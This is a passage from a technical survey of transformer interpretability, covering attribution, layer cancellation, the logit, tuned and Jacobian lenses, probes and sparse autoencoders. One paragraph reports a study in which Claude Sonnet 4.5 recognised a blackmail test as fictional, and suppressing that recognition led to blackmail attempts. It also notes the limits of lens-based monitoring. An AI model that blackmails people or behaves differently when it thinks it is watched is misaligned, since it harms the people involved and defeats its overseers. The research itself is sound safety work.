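where γ is the learned gain. (Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, which splits without trouble, and adds a learned shift, which gives a constant that belongs to no write.) The divisor rms(x) depends on all the writes together. Direct logit attribution freezes it, that is, treats the recorded value as a fixed number. The terms then add up to the actual logit exactly, and the assumption does no harm until someone takes a term for the effect of removing its write.

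A state of two numbers shows the difference. Suppose one layer writes (3, 0), another writes (0, 4), and the output is the first number of the normalised state, with all gains equal to 1. The state (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54, so the output is 0.85, all of it in the first layer's term. Without the second layer, the state would be (3, 0), with a root mean square of 2.12, and the output would be 1.41. The second layer therefore lowers the output by 0.57, even though its own term is zero.

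For small changes the error has a simple form. Let a change Δ in the state consist of a part parallel to x and a part perpendicular to it. To first order, the normalised state changes by

(γ / rms(x)) ⊙ (perpendicular part of Δ)

whereas a frozen divisor gives the same expression with the whole of Δ. Freezing is therefore accurate for changes perpendicular to the state and wrong for changes along it, which the normalisation removes completely. A write that makes up much of the state has a large parallel part, so the assumption is weakest for the writes that dominate the stream. Since every sublayer normalises its own input, the same caution applies to each step of a path expansion.

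### Additive but not linear

Researchers often justify such methods by the linearity of the residual stream. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt asks what the stream is linear in. A state is a weighted sum of the writes before it, with every weight equal to 1. But when an experimenter adds a vector v to the stream after sublayer q, as people do to steer a model's behaviour, the architecture does not guarantee that a later state will change by v, or even by a simple function of v. Every sublayer after q reads a changed state and passes it through a normalisation and an activation function, and attention may draw on other tokens than before. The later state is still a sum of writes, but many of those writes have changed.

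Hewitt adds that a plain network is linear in the same sense, since its state is also a weighted sum of all its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. The fact that a state is a weighted sum therefore doesn't guarantee anything about interventions.

This disposes of the word "linear", but the difference in weights still matters. In a plain network the old state is gone after one layer. In a residual network v itself stays in the sum, and the total change in a later state is

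v + Σ_i (w′_i − w_i)

where w_i and w′_i are what a later sublayer writes without and with the intervention. Additivity thus splits the change exactly into a part carried over and the responses of later sublayers. The architecture does not limit the size of those responses, so they have to be measured.

Hewitt places a normalisation on the MLP's output and concludes that the MLP's write is not even linear in the activity of its hidden units. This applies only to models that normalise there, such as Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. In a model that normalises only the MLP's input, the write is exactly a sum over hidden units, so it can still be attributed to single units.

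He accepts that the logits are linear in the last normalised state, which direct logit attribution relies on. He also accepts that adding vectors to the stream often works, perhaps because residual connections make functions that use the additive path easy to learn. He concludes that trust in such methods must come from their results, since the architecture gives no reason to trust them in advance.

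### Erasure in a four-layer model

The responses often point against the write that caused them, so they matter more than responses in arbitrary directions would. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, documented an early case in a four-layer model with a stream of 512 numbers. They tracked each head's output with the ratio a · b / |b|², which measures how much of a write b is present in a later state a. For one first-layer head, the ratio stayed near 1 until the end of the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of the eight heads in that third layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91% of the first-layer head's output.

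To test whether these six heads were responding to that output, the researchers subtracted it from the states the heads use to compute their values. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to the output itself.

Direct logit attribution gives the first head a positive term and the six erasing heads negative ones. The sum is correct, but the first head's term alone overstates the head's effect. Across 30 text samples, the erasing heads cancelled on average about 61% of that term.

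Janiak and colleagues also built prompts on which the attribution misleads. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model favours "bottom" over "top" by 1.07 logits, and the attribution assigns a sizeable share of that preference to the first-layer head. Feeding this head states from 300 unrelated texts left its share almost unchanged, whereas doing the same to other high-scoring heads sharply changed theirs. The first-layer head writes much the same vector whatever the prompt, and that vector happens to point towards "bottom". The researchers chose the four test words for this alignment, so the prompts show that the attribution can mislead, but not how often it does. All of this work concerns one head in one small model.

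### Neighbouring layers that cancel

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that the pattern is widespread. They computed the cosine between the total writes (attention plus MLP) of every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the writes of neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, while those of layers further apart did not. The average cosines between neighbours were typically between −0.3 and −0.15. Random vectors of 4,096 numbers have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so the effect is far too large to be chance.

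The cancellation develops during training. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of pretraining, had appeared in the middle layers by 21% and grew from there. MLPs produce most of it, since their outputs oppose those of both the preceding attention sublayer and the previous layer's MLP. It also varies between tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 of the 31 neighbouring pairs had a cosine below −0.1 on newline tokens, compared with 7.6 on the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation also had high counts. Each further 1,000 tokens of preceding text added about one cancelling pair.

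The researchers ran two further experiments to find the mechanism. In one, they multiplied a layer's write by factors between 0 and 2 before the next layer read it. The next layer wrote against it more strongly as the factor increased, and the relationship was nearly linear. In the other, they took the next layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input, made it symmetric, and examined its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer exactly undoes a change in the direction of the corresponding eigenvector, 0 means that it leaves the change alone, and +0.5 means that it adds half as much again. Among the fifty eigenvector directions that held most of the previous layer's write, the eigenvalues clustered near −1 and +0.5.

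Because some directions were undone and others reinforced, Patrawala and colleagues suggested a "propose-and-reject" reading, in which a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, using more context, deletes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might delete the first two. This reading would explain why tokens that depend heavily on context show more cancellation. It would also make cancellation useful to analysts as a record of the candidate features that the model wrote and then deleted. The researchers say they did not test this reading.

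### Attention, co-writing and damping

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) provide such a test in *Closed Gates Leak*. They first reran the released code and clearly reproduced the effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, the mean cosine was −0.133 over layers from one eighth to five eighths of the depth, and the most negative pair in that range reached −0.229. The average of about −0.2 that Patrawala and colleagues report therefore fits the strongest pairs in their main model better than the typical ones.

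They then asked what the next layer would have written if the previous layer's write had been missing. Let v be that write. The next layer's output along v, in units of v's own length, is

A + C − D

A is what the next layer's attention writes along v. C, the co-writing, is what its MLP writes along v with v removed from the MLP's input. D, the damping, is how much less the MLP writes along v because v is present. The equation holds by definition. Neighbouring layers cancel whenever D is larger than A + C.

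Dam and Gopalakrishnan applied the split to sixteen models with at most 8 billion parameters. Ten have gated MLPs: three Llama models, TinyLlama, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini, OLMo-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of many small MLPs. Four have no gates, and two are versions of Llama-2-7B that other groups retrained with ReLU, an activation function that outputs exactly zero for negative inputs. The values below are averages over the same range of layers. They exclude the first token, the five largest dimensions and the part of each layer's write that all tokens share, because a few huge values can otherwise determine the sign of a cosine.

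| Model | MLP | Attention A | Co-writing C | Damping D | A + C − D | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | gated | −0.022 | 0.275 | 0.497 | −0.244 | −0.222 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | gated | −0.060 | 0.208 | 0.336 | −0.189 | −0.184 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | gated | −0.007 | 0.148 | 0.276 | −0.135 | −0.127 |
| Mistral-7B | gated | 0.006 | 0.135 | 0.177 | −0.036 | −0.035 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | gated, mixture of experts | 0.005 | 0.190 | 0.118 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
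| ReluLLaMA-7B | gated, ReLU | 0.011 | 0.071 | −0.006 | 0.089 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-160m | no gate | 0.036 | 0.160 | 0.361 | −0.165 | −0.155 |
| GPT-2 | no gate | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.141 | 0.178 | 0.148 |

A model can damp the previous write without cancelling it. GPT-2 was one of the exceptions that Patrawala and colleagues found, and they suspected that its use of dropout was the reason. The split shows that GPT-2's MLPs do damp the previous write, but attention and co-writing add more in its direction than the damping removes. Over the training of OLMo-1B, co-writing stayed between 0.120 and 0.175 while damping rose from 0.004 to 0.304, and the cosine turned negative between 33 and 64 billion tokens.

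The same split explains the scaling experiment without any selection of features. If an MLP damps whatever it reads at a roughly constant rate, doubling a write doubles the opposition to it. Removing the write leaves only A + C, which is usually positive. When they removed the write, Patrawala and colleagues did see the next layer write in its direction, which they took for a compensating effect.

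### What damping does to the account

Suppose a layer writes 2 units in some direction, and the next MLP reduces that write by 30%. Even without the earlier write, this MLP would write 0.4 units in the same direction, and attention writes nothing there.

| | Earlier layer writes | Next layer writes | State after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.0 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 1.8 |
| Earlier write removed | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
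| Difference | 2.0 | −0.6 | 1.4 |

The decomposition assigns 2 to the earlier layer, but removing that layer's write changes the later state by only 1.4. The difference of 0.6 comes from the next layer's response to the write. The visible cancellation is smaller, because the next layer's own term is only −0.2 and co-writing hides the rest of its response. In ablation experiments, the same response appears as compensation by later layers.

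Later layers also respond to the write. In the gated models, the MLP two layers after the write damps it at 90% to 95% of the rate of the first MLP after it. The cosine between layers two apart is still close to zero, because the layer between them has already removed part of the write and attention tends to write in the direction of what is left. A near-zero cosine between distant layers is therefore not evidence that the later layer doesn't act on the earlier layer's write.

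One correction factor can't be used for every term in an attribution, because the damping varies too much between directions. Averaged over directions, the ten gated MLPs cancel 15% to 46% of what they read. But within each model, only 62% to 78% of directions shrink, and the rest grow. The most strongly damped 5% of directions shrink by at least 77%, while the most strongly amplified 5% grow by at least 33%. Measuring the effect of a particular write therefore requires intervening on that write.

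### Why a closed gate still writes

In a gated MLP, one hidden unit adds

φ(g · z) (u · z) d

to the stream. Here z is the normalised state, g and u are the unit's gate and up weights, d is its output direction, and φ is Swish (also called SiLU) or the similar function GELU. Dam and Gopalakrishnan call a gate closed when g · z is zero or negative. Both functions dip below zero there, Swish to −0.278 and GELU to −0.170, so a closed gate passes on a small negative multiple of what the unit reads.

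A unit whose output direction d points the same way as its input weights u strengthens what it reads when its gate input is positive, and weakens it when the gate input is negative and the gate is closed. If u · z is 2, a gate input of +1 gives a Swish value of 0.73, so the unit adds 1.46 d. A gate input of −1 gives −0.27, so the unit adds −0.54 d. In the layers measured, between 53% and 91% of the units have output weights that lean towards their input weights, and between 62% and 83% of all gates are closed at any one token. Each closed unit subtracts a little of the direction it reads, and a layer has thousands of them.

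These closed, aligned units account for 71% to 140% of the damping of the previous write in the ten gated models. The share can exceed 100% because open units of the same type have the opposite effect. ReLU passes nothing through a closed gate, and the two ReLU versions of Llama-2-7B kept about 11% of the original's average damping. Those versions were also trained further, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the activation function.

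Elhage and colleagues suspected that damping comes from MLP units whose output weights oppose their input weights, and in Pythia and GPT-2 it does. In most gated models, it comes from units whose output weights align with their input weights, so a search for opposed weights would miss them.

### Does the next layer single out the previous write?

If a layer rejected candidates that the previous layer had proposed for a token, it should damp the previous layer's write at that token more than it damps an unrelated vector. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by measuring how much the MLP at a given token damped three directions: the previous layer's write at that token, the previous layer's write at another token in the same document, and a random direction. In all ten gated models, the MLP damped the other token's write at least as much as the token's own, with ratios of own to other between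 0.88 and 0.99. The damping of the token's own write was within 9% of that of a random direction in nine of the models and 20% higher in Phi-3-mini.

They also repeated the eigenvalue test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the original text and the same method of choosing layer pairs. The first two columns of figures cover the fifty eigenvector directions that hold most of each vector. The last column gives the layer's total response along the vector, where −1 would mean the layer removes the vector completely.

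| Vector | Eigenvalues below −0.75 | Eigenvalues above +0.25 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous layer's write | 37% | 29% | −0.339 |
| Same layer's write at another token | 41% | 16% | −0.350 |
| Random direction | 18% | 8% | −0.306 |

The two clusters that had suggested selection appear in the token's own write, but they also appear in the write from another token, and the layer shrinks all three vectors by about a third. The one remaining difference is that the token's own write has nearly twice the share of strongly reinforced directions. A defender of propose-and-reject could take this as a sign that the layer keeps what fits the context.

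These measurements remove most of the support for propose-and-reject that came from cancellation, but they don't rule out that models reject some features. They compare whole directions, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan note that testing particular features would require a dictionary of features. Until someone runs that test, a negative cosine between neighbouring layers is weak evidence about which features a model proposed and then rejected.

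### Training the damping away

A mechanism found by measurement might be a by-product of something else, so Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed it. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a further 249 million tokens and multiplied the negative side of every gate activation by a factor that fell gradually from 1 to 0 and stayed at 0 for the last 118 million tokens. They also trained a control model from the same weights on the same data, with its activation unchanged. The results are means over three runs.

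| | Before | Negative side removed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between neighbouring layers | −0.184 | +0.021 | −0.170 |
| Damping of the previous write | 0.336 | −0.002 | 0.320 |
| Co-writing | 0.208 | 0.082 | 0.202 |
| Loss | – | 2.888 | 2.723 |

The damping and the cancellation both disappeared, and the model did not develop another way to produce them. Llama-3.2-1B behaved the same way in a single run. Its cosine rose from −0.222 to +0.148, compared with −0.181 in its control.

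The altered models also predicted text less well, with a loss 0.165 higher than the control's for Qwen and 0.341 higher for Llama. In Qwen, the gap was still narrowing when training ended. Cancellation may have vanished because the gates no longer leaked or because the models had become worse. A separate experiment without retraining is evidence against the second explanation. In the ten gated models, zeroing the smallest half of all gate activations, most of them from closed gates, reduced the damping to 74% to 89% of its original value. Zeroing enough open gates at random to raise the loss by the same amount left the damping at 98% to 102%.

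A model trained with leaking gates may have come to depend on them, so the loss figures do not show whether damping is useful. In 51-million-parameter models trained from scratch, removing the negative side left 32% of the damping and did not detectably change the loss (3.439 without the negative side, 3.441 with it). But none of these small models developed cancellation, and with only two runs of each version, a difference below about 0.01 would have been undetectable.

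Larger models may also behave differently. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured only one model above 8 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Its gates leak in the same way, and its average damping is small, at 0.063. But its MLPs did not damp the previous layer's write (D = −0.013), and its neighbouring layers reinforced each other, with a cosine of +0.187.

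## Reading what the residual stream carries at each depth

Splitting a state into writes shows which layers produced it, but not what the vector represents. Interpreting the vector requires a decoder, and each decoder makes its own assumptions, which limit the conclusions that a successful reading can support.

### The logit lens

The first widely used decoder was the model's own last step. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist took intermediate states of GPT-2 and applied the final normalisation and the output directions W_U to them directly:

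logit lens(x_l) = softmax(W_U norm(x_l))

The final state is x_l plus all later writes, so applying the lens to x_l treats those writes as zero. The lens returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which looks like a running guess at the next word. In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, the earliest guesses were nonsense or merely words of a suitable kind. By the middle layers, the eventual answer was usually among the top candidates.

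The architecture doesn't guarantee this. A model could rotate its state at every layer and still perform the same computation, but the lens would then return gibberish. Nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 avoids this because residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the coordinates unchanged. A meaningless reading is therefore weak evidence that content is missing. In one test, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" at the end of a phrase that had already appeared word for word. The lens ranked "plasma" low until the last few layers, though the model must have kept the word somewhere to copy it.

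The post also contains an early misreading. Nostalgebraist first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input after one layer, because the lens distribution there was already closer to the final output than to the input token. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples from one distribution using a code designed for another. Readers pointed out that it is not a true distance, since its value depends on which distribution comes first. The jump after the first layer was far smaller when measured from the input instead. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands among 50,257 tokens.

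The logit lens worked less well on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M. The lens also favoured certain tokens regardless of the text. Averaged over many texts, its probabilities for GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most depths. By the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

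### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues traced these failures to two causes. Later writes are not zero on average, and the directions that represent a given feature drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix and a learned vector at each layer:

tuned lens(x_l) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l x_l + b_l))

They froze the model and fitted A_l and b_l to bring the lens distribution as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The fitted lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. They also took the directions that most influenced the lens and removed them from the model's own states. These directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too.

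The training objective creates a different problem. It rewards any correlation that helps predict the output, including one that lets the lens predict the result of a computation the model has not yet done. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) examined tuned lenses for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the model, A_l was nearly the identity, and the whole advantage over the logit lens came from b_l, which is the same for every input, so better predictions at those depths were no evidence about what the state contained.

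### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the fitted matrix with an averaged derivative. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses

J_l = average of ∂x_{final,t′} / ∂x_{l,t}

lens(x_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l x_l))

The derivative describes how a small change in the state of token t at layer l changes the final state of the same or a later token t′. J_l is the average of this derivative over both token positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. Setting J_l to the identity gives the logit lens. Multiplying J_l by the output directions yields one vector per vocabulary token. A state that points along the vector for "spider" makes the model more likely, in an average context, to say "spider" now or later.

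A derivative and a regression both give a linear approximation, but they can differ in what they detect. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, argues that this is because an infinitesimal change is too small to trigger further computation. For example, let s be 1 when a state represents a spider and 0 otherwise, and let a later layer write "eight" whenever s exceeds 0.5. Over real prompts, s predicts "eight" perfectly, so a regression gives a slope of 1 and reads out "eight" before the model has computed it. The derivative is 0 at both values of s because a tiny change doesn't cross the threshold. Real activation functions are smoother, so the derivative only partly separates what a state already represents from what later layers compute from it.

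Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two, and the tuned lens came last. Removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate concept also changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the J-lens was worst through most of the network.

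### Unspoken intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues numbered depth from 0 to 100. On Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readings were mostly noise up to about 38, showed abstract concepts from there to about 92, and then showed the next token. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle-layer readings gave "spider". Swapping the state's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, while leaving the rest of the state unchanged, changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of cases on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the Opus 4.5 readings in that order.

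Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect a median of about 17 percentage points of depth earlier than exchanging the answers. If the first exchange worked only because the "spider" vector contains some "eight", both should take effect at the same depth. The reviewer reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but found that the two exchanges were about equally effective on some prompts in that model.

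The lens vectors outnumber the dimensions of the stream, so any state is some combination of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore defined the J-space as the set of non-negative combinations of a few lens vectors, usually 25 or fewer. The J-space part of a state never accounted for more than 10% of the state's variance beyond a random control. To compare the influence of this part with that of the rest, they derived concept vectors from average states, without using the lens, and split each into a J-space part and a remainder.

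| Exchange along | Naming an item: target among top five outputs | Two-step question: target answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Raw J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector in the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance of the concept vectors in the naming task and roughly 10% to 15% in the two-step questions. A decoder can therefore reconstruct most of a state and still miss the part that determines an answer.

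### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

Two further experiments distinguish what a lens can read from what the model uses. In the first, the model saw a Spanish passage and then had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or detect a foreign sentence in the passage. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks. Replacing it with "French" changed the answers in the first two tasks, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected the foreign sentence. Eight passages gave the same pattern.

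In the second experiment, by contrast, the model was asked to continue a text with fixed line lengths and broke its lines at about the right column, although no character counts appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, counts did appear, and shifting them from the forties to the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same shift did not change the line breaks. The model must use some representation of line length to continue the text, but the lens does not show it.

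This gap matters for auditing. In a test scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Removing the directions for such words reduced the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. But Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all strategic reasoning passes through the J-space, or that watching it is enough for monitoring. A well-practised behaviour might bypass it, as line breaking does.

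The researchers make no claim about subjective experience, and they do not say that the model reproduces the full architecture of global workspace theory, the account of human consciousness that gave the paper its title. The lens shows only concepts that fit in one token, so "blackmail" appears as "black", and it does not show how concepts relate to one another. The researchers cannot make sense of some readings.

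### What averaging hides

The average in J_l is meant to remove whatever is peculiar to one context, but it also removes effects that differ between contexts. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. They found such a mismatch in four open models. For a direction v of length 1, they split the response of the lens into three factors:

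‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The factor a(v) is the average size of the model's response to a small push along v. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The factor ρ_τ measures how closely the responses at different later tokens agree, and ρ_c measures how closely the responses in different contexts agree. If a push along v raises a logit by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, ρ_c is zero and the lens does not detect v, even though v affects the logit in every context.

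Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction favoured by the average can account for any share of the variance, however large or small. The J-space's small share of the variance is therefore not by itself evidence that the model reserves a small workspace. Their theory explains which directions the lens favours, but they tested its predictions only on small artificial tasks.

The blank readings in early layers are also ambiguous, because Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails there. *U-Space* (2026) describes a variant, the R-Lens, which limits how much error accumulates in the backward pass and gives cleaner readings of earlier layers. This suggests that the blank readings are at least partly due to the lens.

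### Probes, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A lens can only return tokens. To look for any other property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, researchers usually train a linear probe. It computes

p = σ(v · x + b)

where training sets the direction v and the number b so that p matches the labels on a set of recorded states. A probe with high accuracy shows that a linear function of the state predicts the label. It may do so through something that merely accompanies the property in the training data, and the model may never use that direction.

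Interpretation becomes harder still if features share dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than its stream has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and activating only a few at a time. A stream of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, so additional features must overlap with existing ones. Random directions typically overlap only slightly, with a cosine of about 0.016, so 25 unrelated features active with strength 1 disturb the reading of another feature by about √25 × 0.016 = 0.08. With 2,500 active features, the disturbance is 0.8, almost as large as a signal of strength 1.

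Sparse autoencoders look for these directions without labels. In the basic form, the encoder turns a state into a long list of feature activations, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the state from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i, where λ sets how strongly active features are penalised. Each column of W_dec is then a candidate feature direction. Researchers must still work out what it means, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most, and the reconstruction error may contain something the model needs. The dictionary still covers material that a token lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small share of autoencoder features pointed into the J-space, and that the rest were mostly related to syntax and bookkeeping.

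### Large activations and growing norms

A few coordinates of the residual stream often take values far larger than all the others, which can make unrelated states look alike. For example, if two states of 4,096 numbers both have the value 200 in one coordinate and independent random values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the other 4,095, their cosine is about 40,000 / 44,095 = 0.91.

Belrose and colleagues found this problem in Pythia 12B, where two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate comparisons between layers. When these dimensions are excluded from the comparison, the similarity between layers declines smoothly with distance. The outliers also affect decoders. A tuned lens lost more accuracy when moved from a layer with outliers to one without them than when moved in the other direction. Deleting such dimensions from the model itself can badly damage its performance.

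Cosine similarity between neighbouring layers also rises as the state vector in the residual stream grows longer. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to a state of length 1, the cosine between the old and new states is 0.71. If the state has length 10, the same addition gives a cosine of 0.995. This growth may partly explain the similarity between neighbouring deep layers that Zhu and colleagues call representation collapse. It is safer to subtract the mean state, report similarities with and without the largest dimensions, and compare the vectors that layers add as well as the states.

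### How much of the prompt a state retains

Decoders recover selected properties from a state, but *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) makes a stronger claim in its title, which implies that the state retains the whole prompt. An injective model would always turn different prompts into different states, so the state would determine the prompt.

Whether a transformer is invertible depends on which inputs are considered. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not invertible in the strict sense, because their linear maps, normalisation and attention can all send different inputs to the same output. RMSNorm, for example, gives the same result for x and 2x. The paper treats language models as invertible only when the inputs are restricted. This is consistent because real prompts are strings of tokens, which correspond to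 scattered points among all possible input vectors, and a function can send many vectors to the same output while still sending each of those points to a different one.

Numerical precision also limits how much information a residual state can hold. In the largest GPT-2, the state is 1,600 numbers wide, so at 16 bits per number it holds at most 25,600 bits. Identifying a token from the vocabulary of 50,257 takes up to 15.6 bits, so one state cannot distinguish all possible strings longer than about 1,640 tokens. This limit does not apply to proofs that assume exact real numbers.

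Even if a model retains its input perfectly, it may not use everything it retains. Two prompts that differ in one early word might lead to states that differ by a millionth in one coordinate. An inversion algorithm could in principle distinguish them, but a linear probe would probably fail, and no later sublayer's output would change noticeably. In the two-number network at the start, one number in the final state determined the input's sign exactly but did not affect the output.

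### Which state to read in a model with several streams

The lenses above assume a single stream. With hyper-connections, an analyst can decode one stream, the sum of the streams, or the mix r_l that the next sublayer reads, and the results can differ. Suppose two streams hold u + v and u − v. Their sum is 2u, which lacks v, but a decoder can find v in either stream. A sublayer with read weights (1, 0) receives u + v, while one with weights (0.5, 0.5) receives only u.

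Which state to read depends on the question. Individual streams show whether the model has stored something, and a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several states together, can be used to look for features the streams share. The mix shows what is available to one sublayer. The sum matters for the output in the original hyper-connections, where the model predicts from it. If the columns of the mixing matrix sum exactly to one, mixing alone cannot bring v into the sum, so some sublayer has to read v and write it back with unequal weights or in a changed form.

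For the Gated Residual, the analyst has to run the model's own gated read to get the mix. Attention residuals have no running state, so the analyst can decode only the stored writes and the mix.

The decoder has to suit the chosen state. A logit lens on a single hyper-connection stream applies the output directions to a vector they never receive in normal use. A Jacobian lens can start from any of these states, but the choice changes what the derivative means. The derivative with respect to a stream covers every later use of that stream, while the derivative with respect to r_l covers only what passes through sublayer l.

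### From a reading to a claim

The first step is to choose a decoder whose positive result would answer the question.

| Decoder | How researchers obtain it | What a clear reading supports |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Reuse the model's output step | The state already favours this token |
| Tuned lens | Fit to the final prediction | The model's eventual output is predictable from the state |
| Jacobian lens | Average derivatives over contexts | The state favours saying this token now or later, in an average context |
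| Linear probe | Fit to labels | A linear function of the state predicts the label |
| Sparse autoencoder | Fit to reconstruct states | The state contains a recurring direction, whose meaning needs separate evidence |

A trained probe needs a control task. The analyst gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. If probes score 90% on the real property and 85% on the random labels, much of the success may come from memorising words. The equivalent for a lens is to count how often the target word appears when it should not. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence. When they ran the copying task without that instruction, the concept almost never appeared.

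The next comparison is with a simpler source of the same information. A probe on the token embeddings, or a classifier that sees only the text, shows how much information about the property was available before the layer in question. If the embedding probe does as well as a probe on the layer, the layer probe's success is not evidence that the layer computed the property. For other lenses, the logit lens is the natural baseline because it takes almost no compute and recovers much of the same content in later layers.

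It is worth altering the state along the decoded direction only after that. The alteration tests whether the output changes as the reading predicts, with a change of equal size in a random direction as a control. If the output doesn't change, the property may still influence the model through another direction. This was the case with the Spanish passage, which the model continued in Spanish after its label had become "French".

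## Testing by intervention which paths matter

Altering a state along a decoded direction tests one feature at a time. The earliest interventions on deep networks with skip connections were much cruder. Researchers deleted whole layers from a trained network and counted the extra errors.

### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote out a residual network as nested terms. With two blocks and an input x, the output is

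y = x + F_1(x) + F_2(x + F_1(x))

At each block the signal can go through the branch or around it, so two blocks give four paths from input to output and n blocks give 2^n. Deleting one block removes half of these paths, whereas any deletion in a plain network breaks its only path.

Deleting any layer of a 15-layer plain network reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance. In a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, deleting one block made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that change the size of the state, where the error rose modestly. Deleting more blocks at random raised the error smoothly, from about 6% to around 20% after ten deletions and far higher after twenty. Swapping more pairs of blocks also raised the error smoothly.

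Veit and colleagues then asked which paths training relies on. The length of a path is the number of branches it goes through, and over 95% of the paths in this network go through 19 to 35. They sent gradients back along single paths of chosen lengths and found that the gradient shrank roughly exponentially with length. After they weighted this by the number of paths of each length, almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 branches, which make up 0.45% of the total. They also trained a network from scratch using only 23 randomly chosen blocks per batch, so that path lengths centred on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% for normal training.

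Deleting blocks mostly destroys long paths. In a network of n blocks, the share of paths of length x that survives d deletions is C(n − d, x) / C(n, x), where C counts the ways to choose x blocks. Ten deletions from 54 blocks leave 34% of the paths of length 5, 1.5% of those of length 17 and 0.04% of those of length 27. If the network relies mainly on short paths, deletion should do only mild damage. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports that a 14-layer network with ten parallel branches per block had an error of 6.42%, close to the 6.37% of a 110-layer network with the same number of parameters.

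The count of paths has a weakness, however, because the paths are not separate terms that add up to the output. F_2(x + F_1(x)) equals F_2(x) + F_2(F_1(x)) only if F_2 is linear. *On residual network depth* (Dherin and Munn, 2025) derives an explicit expansion in which greater depth enlarges an implicit ensemble. But a formula for the function does not show that the members of the ensemble work independently after training.

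### An ensemble, or one estimate refined

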